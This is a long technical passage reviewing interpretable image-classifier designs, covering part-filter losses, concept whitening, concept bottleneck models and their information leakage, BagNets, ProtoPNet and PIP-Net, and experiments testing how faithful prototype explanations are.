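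The loss assumes that each image contains one object. It also assumes that categories share no parts, so a network that classifies cats and dogs needs separate filters for cat eyes and dog eyes. The number of filters needed therefore grows with the number of categories, and a layer with 512 filters has too few for even one per category when there are 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues left filters for shared parts to future work.

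They also left textures to future work, because a texture produces many peaks and the loss suppresses all but one. In the 2019 extension, it took somewhat smaller pixel changes to fool the interpretable CNN than the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the missing texture information, although the differences were small compared with the variation between images.

The loss suits only the highest convolutional layers, because lower layers mostly detect textures and simple details. The network is therefore only partly interpretable. The channels that feed a bird-head filter may be as mixed as in any other network, and the fully connected layers that turn the parts into a decision are unchanged.

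Zhang and colleagues also left residual networks out of both the 2018 and the 2019 experiments to keep the evaluation simple. These networks have skip connections, which add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones, so a single feature map can contain patterns from several filters. The omission is a substantial gap because residual networks such as ResNet-50 are among the most widely studied image classifiers.

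A policy network that plays a video game would violate two of the assumptions. A game frame usually shows several objects, and reinforcement learning supplies no category labels for assigning the filters. Using the loss there would require a substitute for the labels.

### Attaching an explainer to a trained network

Training a network to learn interpretable part features can lower its accuracy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, avoided this by leaving the original network unchanged and training a second network, the explainer, to translate the feature maps of a middle layer into part features. Training the explainer requires no category or part labels.

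The explainer sends the original feature maps along two parallel tracks. One has two convolutional layers with the filter loss and masks of the interpretable CNN. The other has an ordinary convolutional layer for textures and anything else that the part filters cannot represent. The explainer scales the two outputs to a comparable size and combines them:

combined features = p · part features + (1 − p) · ordinary features

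Training chooses p, a number between 0 and 1. Two fully connected layers then use the combined features to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding layers in the original network. The loss for each image has three parts:

Loss = reconstruction error − η log p + filter losses

The term −log p falls from about 0.69 when p is 0.5 to 0.05 when p is 0.95, so minimizing it pushes information towards the part filters. The reconstruction error limits this push, because discarding textures makes the original activations harder to recover. The constant η sets the balance between the two terms.

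On the CUB birds, VGG-16's location instability fell from 0.137 in the original network to 0.049 in the explainer. Adding an ordinary layer in the later study reduced it only to 0.097, so extra depth is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. The gains were smaller for networks trained on several categories. VGG-16's instability fell from 0.128 to 0.109, which is 85% of the original value, although the paper claims that explainers had at most 68.8% of the original instability.

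The value of p was between 0.81 and 0.96 for the VGG networks. For AlexNet it was 0.71 on the Pascal VOC animals and only 0.58 on the CUB birds, so a large share of the signal still passed through the ordinary track. When Zhang and colleagues fed the reconstructed activations back into the original networks, classification errors rose by 0.14 to 1.02 percentage points, so the explainer keeps most of the information needed for classification.

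This does not show that the original network uses the same parts, because the explainer has its own filters and different intermediate features can lead to similar reconstructions. The explainer is trained on internal activations, so it copies the network more closely than a model that imitates only the final answers, but Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a network still applies. The value of p describes the mixture of activations, so a p of 0.9 does not mean that parts determine 90% of the decision. Later layers may give a weak texture signal a large weight.

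In the explainer, too, many filters represent the same part. For birds, the researchers counted 58 filters for the head, 167 for the neck and 243 for the torso. They did not test residual networks or DenseNets, a related design in which layers also receive feature maps from several earlier layers.

### Grouping filters to represent regions of any shape

Shen and colleagues removed the position templates in their compositional CNN so that it could represent regions that are not compact, such as sky. They divided the filters of a layer into K groups and trained the filters in each group to respond in the same places. The response can take any shape, so one group can represent the background and another the head.

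The similarity of two filters is sᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ + 1, where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their feature maps over the training images. It ranges from 0 for exactly opposite responses to 2 for a perfect match. For each group, the loss compares the similarities within the group with the similarities between its filters and the whole layer:

Loss = −Σₖ (sum of sᵢⱼ within group k) / (sum of sᵢⱼ between group k and all filters)

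In a hypothetical example with four filters, two respond to heads and two to sky. Each filter has a similarity of 2 with itself, 1.8 with the other filter for the same part, and 0.4 with each of the remaining two. If the head filters form one group and the sky filters form the other, each group has an internal sum of 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6. The four pairings with the other group add 1.6, so the total is 9.2. The ratio is 7.6/9.2 ≈ 0.83 for each group, and the loss is about −1.65. If each group instead contained one head filter and one sky filter, the ratio would be 4.8/9.2 ≈ 0.52 and the loss about −1.04.

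Training has to find both the groups and the filter weights. With the weights fixed, finding the best groups is the same problem as spectral clustering, which divides items into groups according to their pairwise similarities. The program regroups the filters this way after each pass through the training images. For networks that classify several categories, a further term encourages each group to respond mainly to one or a few of them.

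Shen and colleagues applied the method to two VGG networks, two residual networks and two DenseNets. They used five groups for most tasks and 16 for a dataset of faces, where 16 groups produced more detailed patterns than eight. The number of groups, K, therefore determines how finely the network divides an image, and researchers have to choose it in advance.

To compare networks, Shen and colleagues calculated how a filter's responses were distributed over a few labelled regions, such as head, torso, legs and background, and took the entropy of that distribution. They also measured how much of each image the filters covered. At equal coverage, the compositional CNN had lower entropy than both ordinary networks and the interpretable CNN. The interpretable CNN sometimes could not reach high coverage because its filters respond in small areas. Visualisations showed the same difference, with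 compositional filters representing backgrounds and more complex shapes. They also showed a few filters that learned no recognisable pattern.

In this test, ordinary filters were barely more consistent than feature maps that the researchers had shuffled between images. This seems to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that people can usually predict how ordinary channels respond. The results probably differ because the entropy measure is based on only a few broad regions. A filter for feathers would respond on the head, torso and tail, so it would score as inconsistent even though a person could easily predict its responses.

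Coverage is also a poor measure of how varied the patterns are, although Shen and colleagues call it "diversity". It counts a pixel as covered if at least a fifth of the filters respond there. If every filter responded to the whole image, coverage would be complete even though the layer had learned only one pattern.

Removing the templates removes the penalty on a filter that responds to a head and a leg in the same image, and the grouping loss does not replace it. If all the filters in a group responded to both parts, their maps would correlate perfectly and the group would have the highest possible internal similarity. The method therefore makes the filters in a group respond alike but does not guarantee that they respond to a single part. It also uses many filters for each pattern. Five groups in a layer of 512 filters have about 100 members each, so the natural unit to interpret is the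 group, whose members represent small variations.

Handling many categories remains difficult. Shen and colleagues note that each category would get very few filters, which would make the filters less interpretable, so they limited their multi-category experiments to the six Pascal VOC animals.

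## Tying filters to classes and labelled concepts

With the part losses, people have to name each filter after training. A designer who has labels can instead decide before training what a unit should mean. The class labels already used to train an image classifier are enough to tie a filter to a class. Tying a unit to a concept such as "bed" requires example images of beds, and the most demanding methods need a label for every concept on every training image.

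### Class-specific filters

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) ties the filters of the last convolutional layer to classes through a gate matrix G, which has one row per class, one column per filter, and entries between 0 and 1. During training, images take one of two paths through the network. On the standard path, the classifier receives every feature map unchanged. On the gated path, the network first multiplies each feature map by its entry in the row of G for the image's true class.

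Suppose a layer has three filters with average outputs of 5, 4 and 5 for a photograph of a plane, and the "plane" row of G is (1, 0, 0.2). The gated path passes on 5, 0 and 1. To classify the photograph correctly on this path, the network has to put its evidence for planes into the first filter.

Ideally, each column of G would contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. But gradient descent cannot search all-or-nothing values, and similar classes may need to share a filter. Liang and colleagues therefore require only that the largest entry in each column is 1, and they penalise a large total:

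Loss = CE(standard path) + λ₁ CE(gated path) + λ₂ d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all the entries in G, and the penalty d is zero until this sum exceeds a chosen limit g.

The gated path blocks most channels, so its gradients are weak, and the standard path's gradients would outweigh them if both paths were trained together. Training therefore alternates between the two paths. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one pass through the data in every three used the gated path. On these passes, the program updates both the weights and G, divides each column of G by its largest entry, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. On the other passes, it updates only the weights. The finished network uses only the standard path, so it needs no label for a new image.

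In the trained ResNet-20, the entries of G averaged 0.1. This is the lowest possible value with ten classes, so almost every filter belonged to a single class. Each filter also received a score, the highest mutual information between its average activation and any class. The mean score was 0.112 after ordinary training and 0.160 after gated training. A filter that perfectly identified one of the ten classes would score about 0.33, so the typical filter was still far from a perfect class detector.

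Removing the filters tied to "plane" left the network unable to recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most strongly to planes. In a ResNet-152 trained on the six Pascal VOC animals, a single filter's activation map located the animal better than one from an ordinary network for almost every class.

However, a class is a much broader label than a part. A "plane" filter could respond to wings, tails or the blue sky behind them, and the gate would let all three through. The final layer of any classifier already has one output per class, so this method mostly moves the same information one layer earlier. As with the interpretable CNN, a layer can also have fewer filters than there are classes. Some classes had to share filters for this reason in the ResNet-18 that Liang and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

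In network decoupling, by contrast, the image determines which filters are active in every layer, both during and after training. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, added a small module to each layer that averages each incoming channel, passes the averages through two fully connected layers, and outputs a 1 or a 0 for each filter. Extra loss terms make this pattern of ones and zeros predictive of the class, keep it similar to the filters' actual outputs, and hold the share of active filters near a target. Explaining a decision then requires examining fewer filters. But the method doesn't name those filters, and the modules that select them are themselves small networks that need explaining.

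### Concept whitening

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and scale each channel to a mean of zero and a variance of one. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces one of these layers with a module that also removes correlations between channels and then rotates the axes towards chosen concepts.

Removing the correlations is known as whitening:

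ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here z is the list of channel values at one position, μ is its average over the data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. After this step, the covariance matrix is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Whitening does not determine the axes. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the whitened values, their covariance becomes QᵀIQ = QᵀQ = I, so they are exactly as uncorrelated as before. Infinitely many sets of axes meet the condition, and whitening alone gives no reason to prefer the set that lines up with concepts. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to choose the Q that maximises

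Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the example images of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

where the column qⱼ of Q is the axis for concept j.

For example, suppose a whitened layer has two channels, the average for "bed" images is (0.6, 0.8), and the average for "airplane" images is (−0.8, 0.6). If the first channel stands for beds and the second for airplanes, the objective is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If we rotate the axes to q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and q₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), each concept's average is 1 on its own axis and 0 on the other, and the objective reaches its maximum of 2.

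This works perfectly only because the two averages are perpendicular. Airplanes and sky often appear together, so their averages might be only 53 degrees apart. The best perpendicular axes would then each be about 18 degrees away from their concept's average, and sky images would score a third as high as airplane images on the airplane axis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for such pairs. They suggest giving related concepts a shared block of channels and decorrelating only the blocks.

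The example images can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes and took their concepts from COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of labelled object. They updated Q once every 20 batches with the other weights fixed, and trained the other weights with Q fixed. When they started from a trained network, one extra pass through the data was enough.

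The cosine similarity between a ResNet-18 layer's values for images of different concepts averaged 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. Without whitening, adding a loss that trained the layer to classify the concepts left the similarity at about 0.74. A layer can therefore distinguish concepts well even when their directions are similar.

An axis aligned with a concept may detect something else. When the module was in the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A layer that early cannot recognise an airplane, so training aligned the axis with this simpler pattern. Most axes also have no assigned concept, because the networks in these tests learned at most seven concepts at a time.

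Uncorrelated channels can still share information. If one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found such sharing in a concept-whitened network that classified handwritten digits by whether they were less than 4. They aligned two axes with "is 1" and "is 2", but could still predict "is 1", "is 2" or "is 3" from any single axis. The purity tests did not detect this, partly because they reduced each feature map to one number, while the next layer receives the whole map.

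### Concept bottleneck models

A concept-whitened network can still base its decision on unnamed axes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, ruled this out by computing the answer from named concepts alone. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the image, and another, f, computes the answer from those predictions.

They tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays and on the CUB birds. For the x-rays, the network predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then one of 200 species. They trained the two parts in three ways:

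- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to calculate the answer from the true labels.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

A person can correct a concept's score and see the answer change. Suppose f calculates severity as 1.5 times the bone-spur score plus the narrowing score, and g predicts 0.8 for the spur and 0.5 for the narrowing. The severity is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the severity falls to 0.5. In an ordinary network, a linear probe may be able to detect the spur, but it is unclear which activations to change to remove only the spur.

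Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predictions with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, probably because the program picked the groups at random and many were irrelevant. When the program corrected all ten x-ray concepts, independent training gave the lowest error, as expected given that f had learned from true labels. In a jointly trained network with a λ of only 0.01, the corrections slightly increased the error.

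These gains are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. The bird test is also easier than real use because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. Each "correction" therefore supplied the typical value for the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different.

The bottleneck makes only the last step readable, since g is still an ordinary convolutional network. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that heat maps may be poorly suited for this. But species-wide labels could produce this behaviour, because a network that recognises the species from any part of the bird can infer its leg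 colour without using the legs.

### How a concept score leaks

Even a network that predicts every concept correctly can pass hidden information through its concept scores. Suppose two species of bird both have red wings, and "red wings" is the network's only concept. The concept's true value is 1 for every image, so that value cannot separate the species. Joint training can still lead g to output 0.95 for species A and 0.85 for species B. Both scores are above 0.5, so every concept prediction is correct, but f can separate the species perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.9.

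"It has red wings" would then be true of every bird but would not explain any of the answers. If a person corrected 0.85 to the true value of 1, f would change its answer from B, which was right, to A, which is wrong.

This effect is known as leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c is the hard concept value (yes or no) and ĉ is the soft score. Each H is the uncertainty about the class that remains when we know the values after the bar. With equal numbers of the two species, knowing that the wings are red leaves an uncertainty of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is 0.69.

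A score can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this separately from leakage about the class. They report that the two measures together predict how well a network responds to corrections.

### Experiments that detect leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray networks with only one concept each. If the bottleneck worked, each network should do about as well as a model given the true value of its concept. The models given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single scores must have carried more information than the concept. With independent or sequential training, the errors were much closer to those of the models given true values. Margeloiu and colleagues inferred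 that training does not push g to leak extra information if g learns the concepts before f is trained.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur without an incentive. They trained g to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5 on a dataset that contained neither, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. After g was trained, they trained f to predict from its two scores whether the digit was odd or even. f was right 69% of the time, although the true concept labels could give no better than 50%.

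This is because g's score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so digits that look more like a 4 get higher scores. How much a digit looks like a 4 happens to be related to whether it is even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the image onto a few directions, which preserves some of the structure of the data whatever the directions are called.

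The concepts do not need names. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by a random plane through the space of pixel values, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
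| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network with 100 meaningless concepts came fairly close to the 99% accuracy that a similar network reached directly from the pixels. High accuracy with many concepts is therefore no evidence that the network bases its decisions on what the concepts mean.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent yes-or-no concepts, with a positive label if at least two were true. Knowing only two of the concepts allows at most 75% accuracy, because they agree half the time, which settles the label, and otherwise the label depends on the unknown third concept and can only be guessed. The paper gives a limit of about 83%, which is too high. A jointly trained network with only those two concepts was right more than 90% of the time. Adding a spare unit without a label did not solve the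 problem, because the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept.

### Remedies

If g passes only hard values to f, the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 disappears. Parisini and colleagues state that, by definition, independently trained networks with hard concepts cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even hard random concepts allowed 78% accuracy. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. For Parisini and colleagues, a concept leaks if its prediction carries more information than its true value, and the true values of the random concepts already carried information about the digits. Hard values remove hidden information, but a concept can still be useful for reasons that its name does not suggest.

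Hard values also discard real uncertainty, so other remedies keep the soft scores. One is to increase λ, which makes g follow the concept labels more closely. In a synthetic test by Parisini and colleagues, the class was positive if either of two concepts was true. With a λ of 0.01, the scores for one concept resembled the class more than the concept itself, and this effect was much weaker with a λ of 1. Parisini and colleagues also attribute leakage to incomplete concept lists, an f of the wrong form, and concept representations that can hold too much information.

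Concept embedding models illustrate the last of these causes. They represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which improves accuracy but leaves more room for other information. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), such a model had a class-leakage score of 0.098, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, although each figure comes from a single training run. Low leakage can also mean that the concepts play no part in the decision. ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

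*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which concepts may influence each other and each class, and reports that this reduces leakage. It measures leakage as the amount by which accuracy exceeds the best achievable with the true concepts. By this measure, leakage in the three-concept experiment would be at least 15 percentage points. The restriction can block the influence of an irrelevant concept, but it would not help with the two red-winged species, where the information leaks through a concept that f is supposed to use.

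Researchers also disagree about side channels, which let some information go from the image to the answer without passing through any concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* exempts them from its measure because they can legitimately raise accuracy above the limit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats them as a route for leakage like any other. The second view is more useful to someone who wants to correct the network. As Koh and colleagues point out, a side channel may already take account of the concept being corrected, so the correction may not change the answer as intended.

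### The cost of labels and the problem of missing concepts

The CUB dataset has 312 attribute labels for each of its 11,788 photographs. The annotators were not bird experts and often disagreed, for instance about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species. They also dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had. For the x-rays, a single radiologist had judged most of the concepts. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 concepts because they were absent from at least 95% of the training images, which left too few examples to learn from. A bottleneck therefore tends to leave out rare signs, even though a rare sign may decide an individual case.

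Labelling concepts can be worth the effort if the concepts are well chosen. On the x-rays, a concept bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training images to match an ordinary network. But radiologists already use those concepts to grade arthritis, and few tasks come with such a complete list. Parisini and colleagues describe a network that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local tissue sample. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the network may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the network's estimate of the spread as well.

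Since about 2023, researchers have avoided most of the labelling by using models trained on images and their captions. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which reviews this work, the most common choice is CLIP, which can score how well an image fits a phrase such as "red wings". A language model can supply the phrases, for example by listing features that distinguish a cardinal from a robin, and CLIP then scores each image for each phrase. Extending the list takes little work, so fewer concepts should be missing.

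However, these scores are soft and the lists can be long, and under those conditions even random concepts gave high accuracy. A plausible phrase also doesn't ensure that the score measures what the phrase describes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognises men by encoding the name of a basketball team in the score for "young". To detect such cases, it trains one simple classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted ones, and measures how much better the second one does. Like the other leakage measures, this requires true concept labels, so anyone who uses a language model to avoid labelling still has to label at least a set of test images to check whether the names can be trusted.

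## Class scores built from patches, prototypes and aligned weights

Concept bottlenecks need concept labels, and a concept score does not show which pixels produced it. BagNets, ProtoPNet and B-cos networks need only class labels. In all three designs, the score for a class is a sum of contributions that can be displayed on the image. The contributions come from small patches in a BagNet, from matches with stored examples in ProtoPNet, and from individual pixels in a B-cos network.

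### BagNets

In a deep classifier such as ResNet-50, a value in the last convolutional layer can depend on most of the image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) prevented this by replacing many of the network's three-by-three filters with one-by-one filters, which do not enlarge the receptive field. Each position in the last layer of the resulting network, BagNet, depends only on a square patch of the 224-pixel-wide image. The patch is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

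The network calculates 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. Each class's scores are then averaged over all patches to give that class's score for the image, and a softmax turns the image's class scores into probabilities.

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle consists of eight separate patches. The two wheels score 6 each for "bicycle", the frame and the saddle score 2 each, and four patches of grass score 0. The class score is the average, 16/8 = 2, and the wheels contribute three quarters of it. Replacing one wheel with grass would lower the score by 6/8 = 0.75, whatever the other patches showed.

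Patches in a real BagNet overlap, so painting over a wheel changes every patch that touches it. The effects of two changes still add up as long as the changes are further apart than the width of a patch:

score(x) − score(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = [score(x) − score(x + δ₁)] + [score(x) − score(x + δ₂)]

Here x is the image, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes. Ordinary networks lack this property because a wheel's effect on the score can depend on whether there is also a saddle.

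To see what the network had learned, Brendel and Bethge collected the highest-scoring patches for each class. The patches for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", so the network confused book jackets with printed T-shirts. It misclassified a cleaver in one test image as a Granny Smith apple, and the highest-scoring patches showed the apple-like edges of cucumber pieces.

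A deep network still calculates each patch score, however, so readers cannot tell from the map whether the fingers or the green background raised the score for "tench". Brendel and Bethge therefore define interpretability narrowly, as the way a network combines the evidence from its patches.

Averaging also discards the arrangement of the patches. Five loose wheels on grass would score 30/8 = 3.75 for "bicycle", almost twice as much as the real bicycle. A BagNet can detect that an eye is above a beak only if both fit into one patch. This limitation matters more for choosing actions than for naming objects, because the correct move may depend on whether a door is to the left or right of the player.

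Some ordinary classifiers also make little use of how the parts of an image are arranged. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local textures but destroyed overall shapes. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In VGG-16, parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart also had little influence on each other's effects. These interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

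BagNet maps can also help locate the evidence that other networks use. When the researchers masked the 100 small squares that a BagNet with 17-pixel patches rated highest, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class was 0.26. The average was 0.38 when they masked squares chosen by the best of four methods that had full access to ResNet-50. The regions the BagNet identified therefore had more influence on ResNet-50's predictions, although this does not show that both networks use those regions in the same way.

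### ProtoPNet

A BagNet gives each patch a score but no reason for it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, in which the reason for a score is that part of the image resembles part of a training image.

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier, which turn a photograph of a bird into a seven-by-seven grid. The channel values at each grid position form a feature vector of 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype is another vector of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, so a network for the 200 species in the CUB dataset has 2,000.

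The network compares each prototype with all 49 positions. At each one, it subtracts the two lists, squares the differences and adds them up to get the squared distance d². It then converts this into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives log(1.01/0.0101) ≈ 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives log(2/1.0001) ≈ 0.69. A perfect match gives about 9.2, the highest possible value.

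For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these highest similarities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species, and its wing had one of 4.392 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 to the woodpecker score.

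Training has three stages, which the program can repeat:

1. It trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class, and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class.
2. It replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from the training images of the same class.
3. It adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero.

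The loss in stage 1 is

Loss = classification loss + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Clst is the smallest squared distance between any position in an image and any prototype of the correct class, averaged over the images. Sep is the negative of the same average for prototypes of the wrong classes. An image whose smallest squared distances are 0.1 for the correct class and 0.6 for the wrong ones contributes 0.1 to the average for Clst and −0.6 to the average for Sep. Training minimizes both terms, which moves images closer to prototypes of their own class and farther from the others.

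Before stage 2, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. Replacing it with a feature vector from a training image gives people something to look at, but it can also change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by at least

2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The logarithm is always greater than log 2, so with ten prototypes per class the lead has to be almost 14 points. That is more than a perfect match with one prototype can add, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

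The penalty in stage 3 discourages arguments by elimination, such as "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a sparrow". Chen and colleagues report that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the yellow wing stripes of one warbler species. When the closest patches came from several species, the prototype usually represented background, and the program could remove it. On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks.

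### PIP-Net

In ProtoPNet, every class has its own prototypes, so their number grows with the number of classes. In PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, each channel of the last convolutional layer serves as a prototype that every class can use, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes. PIP-Net has no separate prototype layer.

At each position, a softmax across the channels rescales the prototypes' values so that raising one lowers the others. If three channels have values of 4, 1 and 0, they become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) states that this assigns every patch to exactly one prototype, but two channels with equally high values would each receive about half.

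The network then keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a work on chest x-rays, gives the class score as

score of class c = Σₖ w_ck · sₖ, with every w_ck ≥ 0

where sₖ is the highest value of prototype k and w_ck is its weight for class c. Suppose a class has a weight of 3 for one prototype and 2 for another, and their highest values are 0.9 and 0.5. The score is 2.7 + 1.0 = 3.7. Training also pushes most weights to zero, which keeps these sums short. Since no weight is negative, a sign that rules out a disease cannot lower that disease's score. It can only raise the scores of the alternatives.

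*Birds look like cars* (2025), an adversarial analysis of interpretable networks, gives PIP-Net's training loss as a weighted sum of the classification loss and two contrastive pretraining terms. Contrastive training generally makes the features of two altered copies of the same image similar, while keeping the features of different images spread out. A prototype that changes little under such alterations is less likely to depend on details that people ignore.

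However, a PIP-Net prototype is a channel, so no single training patch defines it. People have to interpret it by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly, as they would with a filter in an ordinary network. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often find PIP-Net's prototypes conceptually unclear, and proposes YoursProtoP, an interactive version that adapts the prototypes to individual users.

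### Tests of prototype explanations

A prototype explanation misleads people if two patches have similar feature vectors but do not look alike. Brendel and Bethge raised this objection to ProtoPNet in a 2019 footnote. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested it in two experiments on the CUB bird dataset in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021).

In one experiment, researchers started with photographs in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. They then changed parts of each photograph so that the same prototype matched another region, such as the stomach. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to see. The network still named the right species every time.

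Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on 200 photographs, counting a success when at least one of a photograph's five best-matching prototypes moved to a different region. The success rate was 99.5% for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18 and 93.0% for one based on ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

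This experiment needed noise designed to fool the network, which ordinary photographs do not contain. The other experiment used JPEG compression, which is common. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the images came from two sources. They then compared the network's responses to compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs.

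The compressed and uncompressed images look almost identical to people. In the examples examined, however, removing the compression sharply reduced the similarity to the best-matching prototype. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80% when the test images had the same pattern of compression as the training images and 45% when none were compressed. The network was therefore relying partly on compression marks, although its explanations showed heads and wings.

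Randomly compressing half of the images during training largely closed the accuracy gap. The ResNet-18 version correctly classified 75% of the test images with the compression pattern and 76% of those without it. Its similarities also became more stable but still changed somewhat. This remedy works only if the developers know which irrelevant detail to vary.

The explanations in both experiments are faithful in a narrow sense, because the network did use the similarities they show. But people see two bird heads and assume that the network compared their visible features. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to prevent this misreading by adding a further explanation of each prototype after training, which makes the complete explanation partly post-hoc.

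The highlighted patch can also be misleading. To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges its seven-by-seven similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. In a 224-by-224 image, these values cover about 2,500 pixels, roughly the area of a 50-by-50 square. But in a ProtoPNet based on VGG-16, each position on the map has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. The area that influences the similarity in practice is smaller, but the design doesn't confine it to the box, whereas a patch's score in a BagNet depends only on pixels inside the patch.

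*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the problems with prototype networks, cites a study by Xu-Darme and colleagues that applies sanity checks to these displays. Even a correctly placed box would not show whether the match depended on colour, shape or compression artefacts.

*HIVE* (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a network's predictions. Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree) and Grad-CAM, a method that makes heat maps for ordinary networks. The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell them apart.

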